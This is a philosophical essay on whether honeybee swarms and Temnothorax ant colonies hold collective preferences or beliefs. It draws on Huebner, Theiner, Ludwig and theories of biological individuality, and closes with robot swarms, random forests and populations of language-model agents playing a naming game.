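Many philosophers think that a belief or preference requires the right kind of internal process as well as predictable behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but it would only be looking up its replies. If Block is right, nobody can tell whether a swarm prefers large boxes without knowing how it picks them. Studying that process might also help to decide whether the preference belongs to the workers or to the colony, which behaviour alone could not.

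### Huebner's test for a group mind

The philosopher Bryce Huebner, who believes that some groups have minds, accepts this demand. *Distributing cognition* (Huebner 2008) starts with his cat, who paws at his face when her food bowl is empty. He ascribes beliefs and desires to her because that best explains her behaviour. People explain what companies do in the same way, but they also say that chilled grass seeds "think" winter is over. So we can't tell from the usefulness of such talk which of these things really have mental states.

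In his later book *Macrocognition*, Huebner (2013) adds a test of internal organisation. He holds that a group has a mind when its specialised parts form an integrated system that produces flexible, goal-directed behaviour. He takes this pattern from the individual mind. Tollefsen's review of the book mentions his example of making an espresso. A psychologist explains how someone does this by dividing the task into smaller and smaller ones, until each is so simple that an on/off switch could do it. If a person's mind is an organisation of mindless parts, an organisation of insects could in principle be a mind too.

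Huebner nevertheless wants to ascribe group minds sparingly. He excludes groups in which a few powerful people use everyone else as tools. This doesn't rule out a swarm, since its queen doesn't choose the site. He also excludes behaviour that "bubbles up from simple rules governing the behavior of individuals", such as termites building a nest. The rules each termite follows, and the way their work adds up, explain the nest without any colony-level representation of it.

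*Temnothorax* colonies seem to fall under the same exclusion, since a simple threshold rule may explain how they choose. But simple rules alone can't disqualify a group, because Huebner also explains the individual mind ultimately in terms of on/off switches. The exclusion must therefore depend on whether anything between the rules and the outcome represents the options. In an ant colony, that could only be the number of ants at each nest, so we can't tell whether the exclusion applies until we know what that number represents, if anything.

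Huebner also declines to attribute a capacity to a group when its members already have that capacity and the group's processing is no more sophisticated than theirs. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped to build or launch it. Three of the share prices steadied during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The writer James Surowiecki concluded that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner replies that the traders' own judgments explain the fall, so there is no need to attribute a judgment to the market.

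A group that avoids these exclusions must also have the right architecture. The table sets Huebner's requirements beside the two insects.

| Requirement | Honeybee swarm | *Temnothorax* colony |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that each handle a particular task | Scouts find and assess sites, while other bees warm up and fly when signalled | Scouts find, assess and recruit, while most ants wait |
| Local exchanges that combine what the parts have found | Dances, stop signals and meetings at the site | Tandem runs and meetings in the nest |
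| A shared code that passes on results without the work behind them | A dance gives a site's direction and distance, and roughly how good it is | A tandem run brings an ant to the site but doesn't grade it |

The swarm fits Huebner's account better than the ant colony does, mainly because its bees use a code, the dance. A bee that follows a dance learns where the site is without learning its volume or how the scout measured it. An ant that follows a tandem run has to judge the site from scratch. The swarm isn't a perfect fit either, because scouts for rival sites all do the same job, whereas Huebner has in mind parts that specialise.

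### Why a minimal mind might lack beliefs

Huebner counts a honeybee colony as a minimal mind. In a later essay he also treats ant colonies as parallel information-processing systems that adjust to their circumstances, and his cases include nest selection. However, Wilson reports in *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals* that Huebner thinks it misleading to ascribe collective beliefs and desires to social insects.

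His reason is that minimal minds have only "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. (The philosopher Ruth Millikan took the name from a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.) A waggle dance, for example, both indicates a site 240 metres away and sends bees there. Beliefs are less tied to one response. Someone who believes that a restaurant is noisy may go there or stay away, depending on what she wants.

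The crowd at a nest site, if it is a representation at all, is also a pushmi-pullyu representation. It would mean both that the site is good and that the colony should move there, with no way to separate the two. There is evidence that ant colonies can change their priorities while their information about the nests stays the same, but this separation could lie in the individual workers. Each ant has a standard for nests and a memory of the nests she has seen, and either could change without the other. The crowd reflects both at once. Huebner could therefore accept the evidence and still doubt that the colony itself has a belief and a separate desire.

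He also doubts that most human groups are believers in the fullest sense. One of his better candidates for a mind is a navigation team that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied on a US navy ship. Two sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and a plotter drew lines on a chart that crossed at the ship's position. Blomberg, in another review of *Macrocognition*, agrees that the lines represent the position for the team, just as waggle dances represent sites within a bee colony. But the plotter also understands what the lines mean and can tell when someone has drawn them wrongly. Blomberg finds no evidence that the team has this understanding in its own right. Neither the swarm nor its scouts show any sign of it.

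Huebner treats mental states as things scientists posit to explain behaviour. Wringe, who also reviewed *Macrocognition*, points out that people also use mental terms to deal with one another. Someone negotiating with a laboratory may sensibly treat it as an agent, even if one director's goals explain everything it does. This point is less relevant to swarms, because people don't deal with them in this way.

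### Theiner on shoals, swarms and hunting parties

Even if a group processes information, its members may contribute very different amounts. In *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, Theiner compares a shoal of fish, a honeybee swarm and a human hunting party to show this.

Golden shiners prefer dark water, but a single shiner is hardly better than chance at staying in it as patches of light move about. It merely swims more slowly where it is dark. Shiners also stay close to their neighbours, so when a few slow down in the shade, the rest of the shoal turns towards them. The shoal therefore moves towards darker water, although no fish has measured how the light changes from place to place.

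House-hunting bees are much more capable than shiners. Each scout can tell a good site from a poor one by herself, and the swarm pools these imperfect estimates so that their errors tend to cancel. Theiner concludes that a swarm can't choose well unless its scouts reach a certain level of competence. People hunting a stag need even more competence, because each has to understand the hunt as something "we" are doing and know what the others expect of her. Theiner thinks it safe to assume that neither shiners nor honeybees can do this.

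He overstates what the scouts must do when he says they must compare and rank the available sites. Most scouts see only one site, and his analysis requires only that they grade sites by roughly the same standard.

Theiner's description makes a swarm look rather like Huebner's stock market, since the scouts already judge the kind of thing that the swarm decides. The swarm escapes exclusion because its processing is more sophisticated than a scout's: it weighs reports by the length of the dances, suppresses rival reports and stops at a quorum. The case for ant colonies is weaker. A lone *Temnothorax* worker can also choose between two nests, and although colonies are better at fine distinctions, it isn't obvious that their method is more sophisticated than hers.

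In an earlier paper, Theiner held that bees have no minds. Wilson quotes him as defining a group mind as one that has at least two other minds among its parts, so on this view a hive isn't a group mind but a single cogniser, as a brain is. This view would help those who ascribe attitudes to the colony, because it leaves the colony as the only candidate. But it is hard to reconcile with Theiner's later view that scouts have cognitive competence of their own. Wilson replies that bees do have limited mental states, which is enough for the hive to count as a group mind on Theiner's definition.

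Wilson also describes an alternative to group minds, which he calls the social manifestation thesis. On this view, individuals have some psychological properties that they show only in the right kind of group. An ant that carries nestmates into an unfamiliar nest only when she finds a crowd there seems a clear example. Wilson thinks the thesis works less well for social insects than for people, because insect colonies perceive, remember and decide in ways that no single insect could. That may be true of a swarm, since a lone bee never has to choose a home, but not of *Temnothorax* nest choice, which lone workers can also manage.

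### What the word "cognition" settles

Theiner applies "distributed cognition" to shoals, swarms and hunting parties. In *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, the biologists James Traniello and Aurore Avarguès-Weber object to such broad usage. They find that writers use "collective cognition" interchangeably with "collective intelligence", and that "swarm intelligence" came from robotics. An early definition of distributed cognition by Hutchins required a directing authority, which colonies lack, so they wouldn't qualify under it.

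They also ask whether colony behaviour involves attention, learning and memory, or only innate routines. The answer differs between parts of a single move. Ants that have explored a nest remember it, which is learning by any ordinary standard. Switching to transport at a quorum could be an innate routine, even though the ants adjust the quorum to suit conditions. Labelling the whole move either "cognitive" or "not cognitive" hides this difference.

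Neither choice of word settles whether the colony has attitudes. If "group cognition" means only that individuals contribute different pieces to a result, swarms and ant colonies have it, but so does any team that assembles a radio. That leaves open whether the group has a state that represents something and guides what the group does.

### Whether the members' states explain everything

The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that scientists can explain what a group does from what its members think and how they affect one another, without attributing mental states to the group itself. According to Blomberg, Huebner replies that this argument would also rule out individual minds, since neural processes and their surroundings explain everything a person does.

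That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a lower-level explanation always makes a higher-level one redundant. But a sceptic about group minds can object more narrowly that scouts may well have belief-like states about nest sites, which compete directly with the colony's as explanations. A person's beliefs have no such competitors at the level below, because neurons don't have beliefs.

An account of the scouts' individual states is most likely to leave out how many ants are in a nest at once. Imagine two colonies whose scouts have the same standards and the same memories of a new nest. In one colony, ten ants happen to be in the nest together, while in the other they visit one at a time. Scouts in the first colony are much more likely to start carrying nestmates. Each carrier senses the crowd for herself, so a state of one ant still explains what she does. But she only has to detect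 that the nest is busy. Acting on this helps the colony only because busy nests tend to be good ones, and that depends on how the scouts as a group fill the nests.

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig makes a different objection, based on language. "We lifted the piano" means that each of us contributed to one lifting, not that there was an extra lifter made up of all of us. "The swarm chose the large box" could likewise describe one choice to which hundreds of bees contributed. This reading could be right even if no bee could have made the choice alone, since nobody could have lifted the piano alone either.

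This defeats any argument that infers a group mind directly from what only a group can do. It doesn't show that groups have no minds, and Ludwig allows that a group could in principle have mental states of its own. But he isn't persuaded by the ants and termites that coordinate by responding to traces others have left. He thinks such mechanisms show how a group can seem to pursue a goal intelligently when it isn't, even if natural selection favoured them because they were useful. To answer him, a defender of colony attitudes has to find a state of the colony that stands for something, as well as a benefit to the colony.

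### What a crowd of scouts is for

Ludwig requires such a state to be about something whether or not an observer interprets it that way. He considers the ability to be wrong the hallmark of a representation, and he denies that tree rings represent a tree's age, although they carry information about it.

A theory that bases content on biological function could meet this requirement. Dhein, in *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality*, explains Millikan's version with the example of an ant's alarm pheromone. In the past, ants that reacted defensively to the pheromone did better because there was usually something dangerous nearby. Natural selection preserved the reaction for that reason, so the pheromone means danger whether or not any observer interprets it that way. If an ant releases it when nothing is wrong, the pheromone still means danger, so the signal is false.

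The waggle dance fits the theory easily. Bees that flew where the dances pointed tended to find usable sites, which helped their colonies survive and reproduce. A dance that points to a box an experimenter has just removed is therefore false.

It is less clear whether the number of committed scouts has a function of its own. One could argue that only the dances do, because natural selection shaped how scouts dance and how other bees respond, and the crowd at the site is just the result. Similarly, passers-by can learn something about a restaurant's food from the queue outside, but people don't queue in order to inform them.

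Unlike the passers-by, scouts have an evolved response to the crowd. They start piping when enough bees are at a site, and this response would have been of little use if crowds had not been a good sign in the past. It would help to know whether natural selection also shaped how scouts build up the crowd. They keep returning to a site after inspecting it, which keeps the number high, but they may do so for other reasons, such as checking that the site is still dry.

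The case that the number of insects at a site has the function of indicating its quality is stronger for ants than for bees. A bee's dance varies with the quality of the site, so we could attribute that function to each dance and not to the number of bees at the site. A *Temnothorax* scout's tandem run indicates at most that the nest met her standard. If anything in the ant colony has the function of indicating *how* good a nest is, the number of ants there is the obvious candidate.

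The crowd could also have evolved to show that enough ants know the way to the nest and can act as guides. It could serve both functions, but the ants' behaviour in harsh conditions suggests that indicating the nest's quality is at least one of them. A colony in danger lowers its quorum even though it needs as many guides as before. This makes sense if the crowd is evidence of the nest's quality and the ants accept less evidence when they are in danger.

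A crowd in an ant nest could mean that the nest is suitable or that it is the best available, depending on what explains why crowds have been useful in the past. If it means "suitable", the crowd is false only if the nest is unsuitable. The existence of a better nest doesn't make it false. "Suitable" is more plausible for ants, because nothing is known to respond to the difference between crowds in different nests. In bees, stop signals let support at one site reduce support at another, so a quorum could mean that a site has beaten its rivals.

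A colony could choose a poor nest even if no ant misjudged it. In the threshold model, about 16% of ants have standards low enough to accept the poor nest, which is about 16 ants in a colony with 100 active ants. If ten of them happened to find the nest first, they could form a quorum there even though most of the colony would reject it.

A sceptic can answer that the theory gives each ant's acceptance a function too. If that function is to indicate that a nest is suitable, those ten ants were all wrong, and the crowd's mistake was only the sum of theirs. But natural selection might have favoured the mixture of strict and lenient ants because it makes the number of acceptances reflect how good a nest is. A lenient ant's acceptance of a poor nest would then serve its function, and only the crowd would be wrong. So whether the colony can make a mistake of its own may depend on why its ants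 differ in strictness, which biologists don't know.

Dhein doubts that evolutionary history captures everything biologists mean when they say an insect has information. To explain how insects measure the distance they have travelled, researchers considered the energy the insects use, the movement of the scene past their eyes and the motion of their legs. Each of these would work almost anywhere, which suggests that researchers expect information to be robust. By this standard, the number of scouts is only a moderately good indicator. When five boxes are side by side, the scouts are spread too thinly for a quorum to form quickly, and when a nest keeps changing, tandem runs seem to make the number of scouts reflect its state less accurately.

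### The argument from likeness to brains

Brains and swarms make some choices in such similar ways that it is tempting to attribute similar mental states to both. Discover quotes Seeley on the "astonishing convergence" between "a brain built of neurons and a swarm built of bees". Theiner thinks mathematical models common to both could unify the study of individual and collective cognition.

In 2010 he and two co-authors proposed a principle that would turn this likeness into an argument. It holds that if a process would count as cognitive in someone's head, it also counts as cognitive when a group carries it out. Ludwig replies that the principle depends on what makes two processes the same. If they only need the same inputs and outputs, the principle is false, because it would imply that Block's machine thinks. If the details of the process matter, we need to know already whether a process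 with those details is cognitive, and imagining it inside a head doesn't tell us.

The equations shared by brains and swarms fall between these two options. They describe how support builds up, leaks away and meets opposition, which is much more than inputs and outputs, but they don't specify what the support is for. Similar equations describe two genes in a bacterium that suppress each other until one is on and the other is off, and we don't conclude from this that the bacterium has made a decision.

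Two systems with the same equations would share an attitude only if their corresponding states were also about something and played similar roles in the rest of the system. A monkey that has learned to look left when dots drift left can learn to reach left instead, or to look right. What it sees can guide many actions, and how much it wants the reward can change separately. The number of scouts at a nest site has one known use, to start the move, so it again looks more like a pushmi-pullyu representation than a belief.

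The parts of a colony also differ from those of a brain. A neuron sits in a fairly stable network, and what its activity indicates depends largely on its connections. Ants and bees move about, and over time an ant can meet almost any nestmate. A swarm has a partial substitute for wiring, because a scout's support counts for whichever site she visits or dances for. But each scout can also inspect, remember and reject a site, so she handles far more of the decision herself than a neuron does. The closer the scouts come to having attitudes themselves, the less the swarm resembles a brain in the way that matters for attributing attitudes to it.

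In another of Block's thought experiments, the people of China use radios to reproduce the workings of a single mind. Many people doubt that the nation would feel anything, but an attitude in the thin sense doesn't require experience. If the nation reproduced all the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and actions, it would be much harder to deny that it had beliefs and desires of some kind. A swarm reproduces far fewer of these relations, because it resembles a brain only in how it chooses among a few options.

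Memory might be another similarity between colonies and brains. A network of neurons can settle into any of several stable patterns, which may be one way that brains store memories. Couzin (2008) suggested that animal groups might benefit from stable patterns in a similar way, but noted that nobody had tested the idea. In the swarm of July 1997, site G kept its lead overnight after rain had stopped the dancing. The pattern of dancing could not have preserved the lead while no bees were dancing, so the scouts presumably remembered the site themselves.

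## Whether the colony is one agent

The state that guides a swarm to its new home consists of what a few hundred scouts remember and where they are. The other bees contribute nothing to this state until the scouts rouse them to fly. So even if a collective state explains the choice, it may belong to the scouts alone, or to the honeybee colony over its whole life, rather than to the swarm, which is a brief stage in that life.

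### The scouts, the swarm and the colony

An observer who watched only the scouts could predict which box the swarm would take and roughly when it would leave. This doesn't by itself rule out ascribing the choice to the whole swarm, including the bees that took no part in it. We say that a woman decided to leave a party even though her legs played no part in the decision.

The idle bees are more like legs than passengers, because they warm up and take off when scouts signal to them, whereas passengers have plans of their own and can get off. The scouts couldn't use the new home by themselves either, since a few hundred bees without a queen would soon die out.

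In ants, it is also hard to say which ants make up the active group. About a third of the colony takes part in an ordinary move, but only a handful carry out a reunion, and Doering and Pratt saw one reunion in which a single ant did all the carrying. If the agent were just the ants that did the work, it would shrink from a third of the colony to one ant, even though the task of getting everyone into one nest is nearly the same.

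There is also a case for attributing the preference to the long-lived colony, because the colony benefits from a good choice. A honeybee worker lives only about six weeks in summer, and scouts are among the oldest workers. The bees that pick a roomy cavity will be dead by winter, when the colony's survival depends on the honey it has stored there. But a preference need not belong to whoever benefits from it. For example, the preference for a safe nest hole belongs to the blue tit that picks it, although she is providing for chicks that have not hatched.

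A honeybee swarm lasts as a separate unit for a few days at most, and it is unclear which long-lived colony it belongs to. The swarm has the old queen, but the bees that stayed behind have the comb and the brood, so either half could be considered the continuation of the old colony. This problem doesn't arise with ants, because the same colony lives in the old nest and then moves to the new one.

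### What makes many insects one individual

Philosophers of biology have several criteria for deciding when many living things make up one individual. They often use "biological individual" as a broader term than "organism", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* notes that some suspect that the term lumps several categories together.

One criterion is a shared reproductive fate: members can pass on their genes only if the group succeeds. William Morton Wheeler, who introduced the idea of the superorganism, could find no purpose in an ant colony beyond "maintaining itself in the face of a constantly changing environment" until it could produce new colonies. (*Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes the passage.) A swarm meets this criterion well because the queen and all the workers die if it finds no home. An ant colony with one queen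 is in much the same position. Scouts share this fate with every other bee on the branch, so the criterion gives no reason to treat the scouts as a separate individual.

Another criterion is low internal conflict. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect societies as divided organisms*, contrast social insects, which cooperate for the success of the colony, with most other animal groups, whose members work at cross-purposes. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* ties individuality to how far the members' interests coincide in inclusive fitness, which counts the genes an animal passes on through its relatives as well as its own offspring.

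Those interests don't coincide completely in a beehive. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother. If the queen mated with ten males that each fathered a tenth of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15. Each worker would therefore gain most from her own sons, and more from the queen's sons than from other workers' sons. Honeybee workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. In an ant colony whose queen mated once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375, which is higher than to the queen's son, so she doesn't have this reason to destroy the egg.

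This conflict probably has little effect on where a swarm goes. A swarm on a branch has no comb, so it can't raise brood until it moves into a cavity, and every worker needs a good one regardless of who lays the eggs. Nepotism is rare in social insects because they can't reliably tell closer relatives from more distant ones, so scouts probably don't favour sites that their full sisters advertise. When an ant colony divides, some workers in the queenless half might get a chance to lay, which would give them a reason to stay apart but not to prefer one kind of nest.

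Conflict in a honeybee colony is fiercer when the colony reproduces. The young queens fight to the death, and *Contextual organismality* describes how the colony becomes highly cooperative once only one survives. The old queen has usually left with the swarm by then. Judged by cooperation and conflict, a swarm is more of a unit than the colony is over its whole life.

A group can also count as an individual because its parts are integrated, either physically or through the jobs they do. The bees in a swarm cling together, and the idle ones serve as the swarm's food store. A moving ant colony is less physically integrated, with members spread across two nests and the ground between them. Both groups divide work among their members, which also matters in Huebner's account of group minds.

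The philosopher Mann (2024) sets a stricter standard for organisms in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*. An organism must have a single, centred metabolism, a network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy for the whole. Each bee has one, but the hive does not. Mann adopts this standard partly because some looser ones imply that an insect that is part of a larger organism is less of an organism itself. A honeybee would then be less of an organism than the solitary blue-banded bee, although their bodies work in much the same way. Wheeler thought that colonies were individuals in their physiology as well as in their evolution, but according to *Revising the Superorganism*, biologists now mostly use his term "superorganism" in the evolutionary sense.

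Self-maintenance is harder for a swarm than for an ant colony. An established colony keeps going by replacing the workers that die. An ant colony can do this throughout a move because it takes its brood along, but a swarm has no brood and lives on honey from the old hive. The swarm is still independent for a time, as a migrating bird is while it lives off its reserves. The scouts can replace their losses only by recruiting from the rest of the swarm or colony.

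So a swarm and an ant colony both meet the standards for being an individual reasonably well, except for the metabolic one, while scouts on their own meet them poorly.

### When a swarm or colony divides

A swarm that splits in the air seems to want two things at once. When Seeley and Visscher watched this happen, crowds had formed at both boxes before take-off. In *Moving without a purpose*, Makinson and Beekman gave swarms a choice of four nest boxes and scraped eight swarms into the air while the scouts were still choosing. None reached a box. Three drifted five to ten metres and settled in the grass, and the other five resettled where they had started.

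The scraping itself probably did not cause the failures. Two more swarms got the same treatment after their piping had peaked, and both flew to a box. The eight failed swarms were probably not too cold to fly either, because cold bees would have dropped to the ground.

Most of the eight swarms had scouts dancing for two boxes at right angles to each other. If all those dancers had tried to lead, the swarms should have split or flown between the boxes. Makinson and Beekman suggest that only scouts that have met a quorum at their site act as guides, though they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, the eight swarms had no preference that could guide their flight, even though many of their scouts preferred one of the boxes. Seeley and Visscher's swarm had two such preferences, because two groups of scouts had each met a quorum.

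Swarms of the red dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, often take off while their dancers still favour several directions, and they seem to fly in the average one. This compromise works because the species nests in the open and does not need an exact spot. It would fail for a bee that needs a particular tree hole, because the average of two good directions would lead to neither site.

Ants in a divided colony can also undo each other's work. Doering and Pratt filmed nine reunions between identical nests, and in two of them some ants carried nestmates one way while others carried them back. This could have gone on indefinitely, but carriers were more likely to pause for a long time or give up early when the nests were identical (14 of 22 busy carriers) than when one was better (5 of 17). In another trial, competing carriers left the colony with 70% of its workers in one nest, short of the 80% that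 counted as a reunion.

The ants in a colony split between two nests may all have the same preferences, so the split doesn't necessarily mean that the colony incoherently ranks each nest above the other. Suppose a couple both want a quiet flat, and each signs a lease on a different one without telling the other. Their preferences agree, but they can't keep both commitments. A divided colony can likewise have one consistent ranking of kinds of nest, but conflicting commitments to two particular nests and no settled choice between them.

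The queen's location can determine where a divided colony reunites, but nest quality matters more. In Doering and Pratt's earlier experiment, 14 of 16 colonies that were divided between identical nests reunited in the one that held the queen. When she was in the worse of two nests, all 14 colonies that reunited moved her to the better one.

Most colonies divided between two mediocre nests stayed apart, perhaps because some colonies don't prefer to live together. Some *Temnothorax* species spread across several nests in spring and reunite in autumn, and *T. rugatulus* may do the same. If so, an observer who assumed that every colony wanted a single home would mistake normal behavior for indecision.

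A colony that commits to two nest sites at once is still one colony, because the half without a queen can't produce new workers and so can't last long by itself. A group can therefore be one biological individual and still act like two agents for a few hours.

### Whether an agent has to be an individual

Many philosophers think that an agent must be an individual. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde made this a condition of agency, along with acting on the environment and having goals or norms. They reasoned that something can act on its surroundings only if it is distinct from them. If the boundary exists only because an observer chose to put it there, the agent is the observer's invention. On a later version of this view, an agent creates its own boundary through processes that sustain one another.

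According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that an evolved thing must have "unity of purpose" for it to make sense to treat it as an agent. If its parts have different goals, no single goal will explain what it does. A swarm looking for a home has this unity, since its members all need the same thing. The scouts also have it, but this doesn't distinguish them from the rest of the swarm, which shares their purpose.

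Mann agrees that an agent needs boundaries but denies that they must be those of an organism. On her account, the main agent is the whole whose parts ultimately sense, decide and act for its survival. She concludes that a beehive is an agent and a unit of evolution but not an organism. A worker bee is an organism with some of an agent's capacities, but it is not the main agent. Mann also applies this account to honeypot ants, some of which spend their lives hanging from the nest roof with their abdomens full of food for the colony.

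Mann ranks the hive above the bee because the hive's goals matter more to the bee than its own survival. That is not enough, because a bird may risk its life for its chicks without becoming a mere part of the family. Mann also says little about attitudes. *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024) distinguishes minimal, intelligent, rational and intentional agents, and a plant that keeps itself alive might be a minimal agent without believing or wanting anything.

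Attitudes don't require biological individuality either. A company can meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency even though its employees share no metabolism and have children of their own. The criteria for individuality therefore can't show whether a colony has preferences. If a colony does have them, the criteria are more useful for deciding where the agent's boundary lies.

For honeybees, the evidence favours treating the swarm as the agent. Swarms with a caged queen set off for their chosen box but came back to her. Turning back makes sense if the goal is to house the whole swarm, including the queen. It would make little sense if the agent were the scouts and their goal were a good cavity, since they had almost reached one. Biologists have observed each swarm making only one or two choices, so the evidence doesn't support treating the colony as one agent throughout its life.

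Ant colonies move repeatedly, and a series of choices can change what they look for in a nest. Whatever holds those priorities must last from one move to the next, which is a reason to attribute them to the colony rather than to the group of ants active in a particular move. However, some workers are consistently more active than others, so the same few ants might have carried the priorities from move to move.

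The passive ants are also a harder case than the idle bees, which fly to the new home themselves. Colonies that experimenters had split used a lower quorum, which suggests that the size of the whole colony affects the decision. But splitting a colony removes scouts as well as passive ants. A better test would be to remove only ants that had never left the nest and see whether the scouts then used a lower quorum.

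## What the insect cases imply for systems of many AI agents

Engineers have built robots that choose between options much as honeybee swarms do, and researchers have tested whether groups of language models have biases or information that their members lack. As with a colony, we can ask when an aim or a belief belongs to the group and not just to its members. These groups also help to test possible answers, because some have members that store a single option and others have members that can explain at length what they are trying to do.

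### Robots that follow the bees' rules

Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, put 50 small robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. In the basic task, the swarm had to settle on the more common colour. Each robot supports one colour at a time. It samples the floor as it drives, then broadcasts its colour for longer if it found more of it, much as a scout bee dances longer for a better site. It then reads a message from a random neighbour. If the message is for the other colour, the robot becomes uncommitted and stops broadcasting, and only then can another robot recruit it. Bees use stop signals to produce the same effect, called cross-inhibition.

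A single robot's estimate is very unreliable, but the swarm usually agrees on the right colour. In 24 experiments with real robots, the results closely matched the models' predictions. Zakir and colleagues also studied a simpler rule, in which a robot adopts the colour its neighbour names. That rule works well if robots learn only from one another, but it often leads to deadlock when they have other sources of information.

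Such information might come from a stubborn robot that never changes its colour, from a robot's own glance at the floor, or from a message that an attacker has altered. The model treats all of these alike. If a fraction *η* of updates come from such sources, and a fraction *η*ₐ of those favour red, the chance that the next update favours red is

(1 − *η*)*x* + *ηη*ₐ

where *x* is the chance that an ordinary message from a neighbour favours red. With *x* = 0.6, *η* = 0.2 and *η*ₐ = 0.3, the chance is 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54. List, Elsholtz and Seeley's formula for a scout taking up a site has the same form, with one part for her own discoveries and another for other bees' dances.

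The source matters when we ask what the swarm believes, because an agent gets evidence from looking at the floor but misinformation from an altered message. The same equation describes both cases, so it can't show whether the swarm has learned something or been misled.

The robots are a hard case for any account that infers attitudes from the choice process alone. A robot that stores one colour and a rough score hardly has beliefs, so we can't use the robots' own attitudes to explain the choice instead of the swarm's. If the bees' way of choosing were enough for a collective preference, the robot swarm would have one too. It seems more reasonable to say that the robot swarm merely settles on the more common colour, a description that is as short as one that attributes a preference and predicts just as much. A honeybee swarm does more with its choice, since it has to live in the site it chooses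 and keeps searching if it has no site.

On a theory based on function, the robots' majority might still have content. The engineers chose these rules because they make the majority match the more common floor colour, so a majority for the rarer colour would be a mistake. But the majority gets that function from the engineers' purposes, so it would probably not meet Ludwig's requirement that states be about something in their own right.

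### Ant colonies and random forests

A random forest is a standard machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction by working through a series of simple questions about the case. The trees differ because each is trained on a random sample of the data, using a random selection of features at each step. In *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026) claim that an ant colony choosing a nest and a random forest are isomorphic, meaning they have the same mathematical structure. Ants correspond to trees, recruitment to each tree's weight, and the quorum to the forest's final output.

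They build on a standard result about averages. If each of *M* trees has variance *σ*² and any two trees have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the forest's prediction is

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*M*

With *σ*² = 1, a forest of 100 uncorrelated trees has a variance of 0.01. If the correlation between trees is 0.3, the variance is 0.307, and adding trees can never bring it below 0.3, because averaging removes only the errors that trees make separately.

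The account of the ants is much less convincing. In the model, all the ants are identical. Each keeps an estimate of every candidate nest's quality, along with how uncertain that estimate is, and recruits at a rate proportional to the estimated quality. Real *Temnothorax* workers usually know only one or two nests, seem to differ in their standards, and don't recruit harder for a very good nest. Fokoué and colleagues also argue that the colony's estimate will converge on the best nest given unlimited time, but real colonies stop at a quorum and sometimes choose a worse nest.

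The paper acknowledges that recruitment changes over time, whereas a random forest's weights are fixed after training, but it argues that recruitment has stabilised by the time of the quorum. By then, however, the ants have already influenced where other ants went, while the trees in a forest never influence one another. The paper's treatment of forests is also inconsistent. It gives *ρ*ₘₐₓ(1 − *m*/*p*) as an upper limit on the correlation between trees, where *m* is the number of features considered at each step and *p* is the total number. When the trees consider every feature, this limit is zero, but the paper defines the correlation in that case as *ρ*ₘₐₓ.

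Even a flawless proof that a random forest and an ant colony share all their mathematics would not settle whether the colony has attitudes. A forest that estimates house prices produces a figure, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. The forest has no preference about the price. Any preference the colony has would therefore have to come from something outside the shared mathematics, such as how the colony uses the result.

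### Biases that appear in a population

Groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow experiments closer to those on lone ants and colonies. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a population.

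Populations of all four models agreed on a letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Every letter is equally good, so agreeing means breaking a tie, as when an ant colony chooses among identical nests. But some letters won much more often than others.

Individual bias explained some of this. When agents could use the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start. When the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, agents running two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant bias in their first choice, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

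To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues cut the game down to two letters, in one case M and Q. After a first success, an agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a first failure it switched 97.3% of the time. The bias appeared at the third choice. After one history of two failures, an agent chose M with probability 0.85, but after the same history with the letters exchanged, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. If the two histories are equally common, agents with these memories choose M about 70% of the time, and each success with M then makes further successes more likely.

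The bias was therefore in the single agents, but it appeared only when they had memories, which came from the population. We can explain the result by what each agent does with a given history and how often each history occurs, without attributing a preference to the population.

Experiments with decoys found the reverse in ants, where lone workers had a bias that colonies lacked. But an agent tested alone, like a lone ant, is in a different situation from one in a group, because on its first turn it has no past games to respond to. Ashery and colleagues could make a fairer comparison because they could give a single agent any memory.

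The population's bias is a poor candidate for a preference because a population that has settled on its less favoured letter stays with it indefinitely, whereas ant colonies sometimes leave an intact nest for a better one. Ashery and colleagues could overturn a convention by adding enough agents that always used the other letter, and they needed more of these agents when the convention was the favoured letter. The favoured convention is therefore more stable, but nothing leads a population that has settled on the other letter to switch to it. The agents' own preferences are also uncertain, because each one was prompted to predict a player's next move, not to say which letter it preferred.

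### Information that no single agent carries

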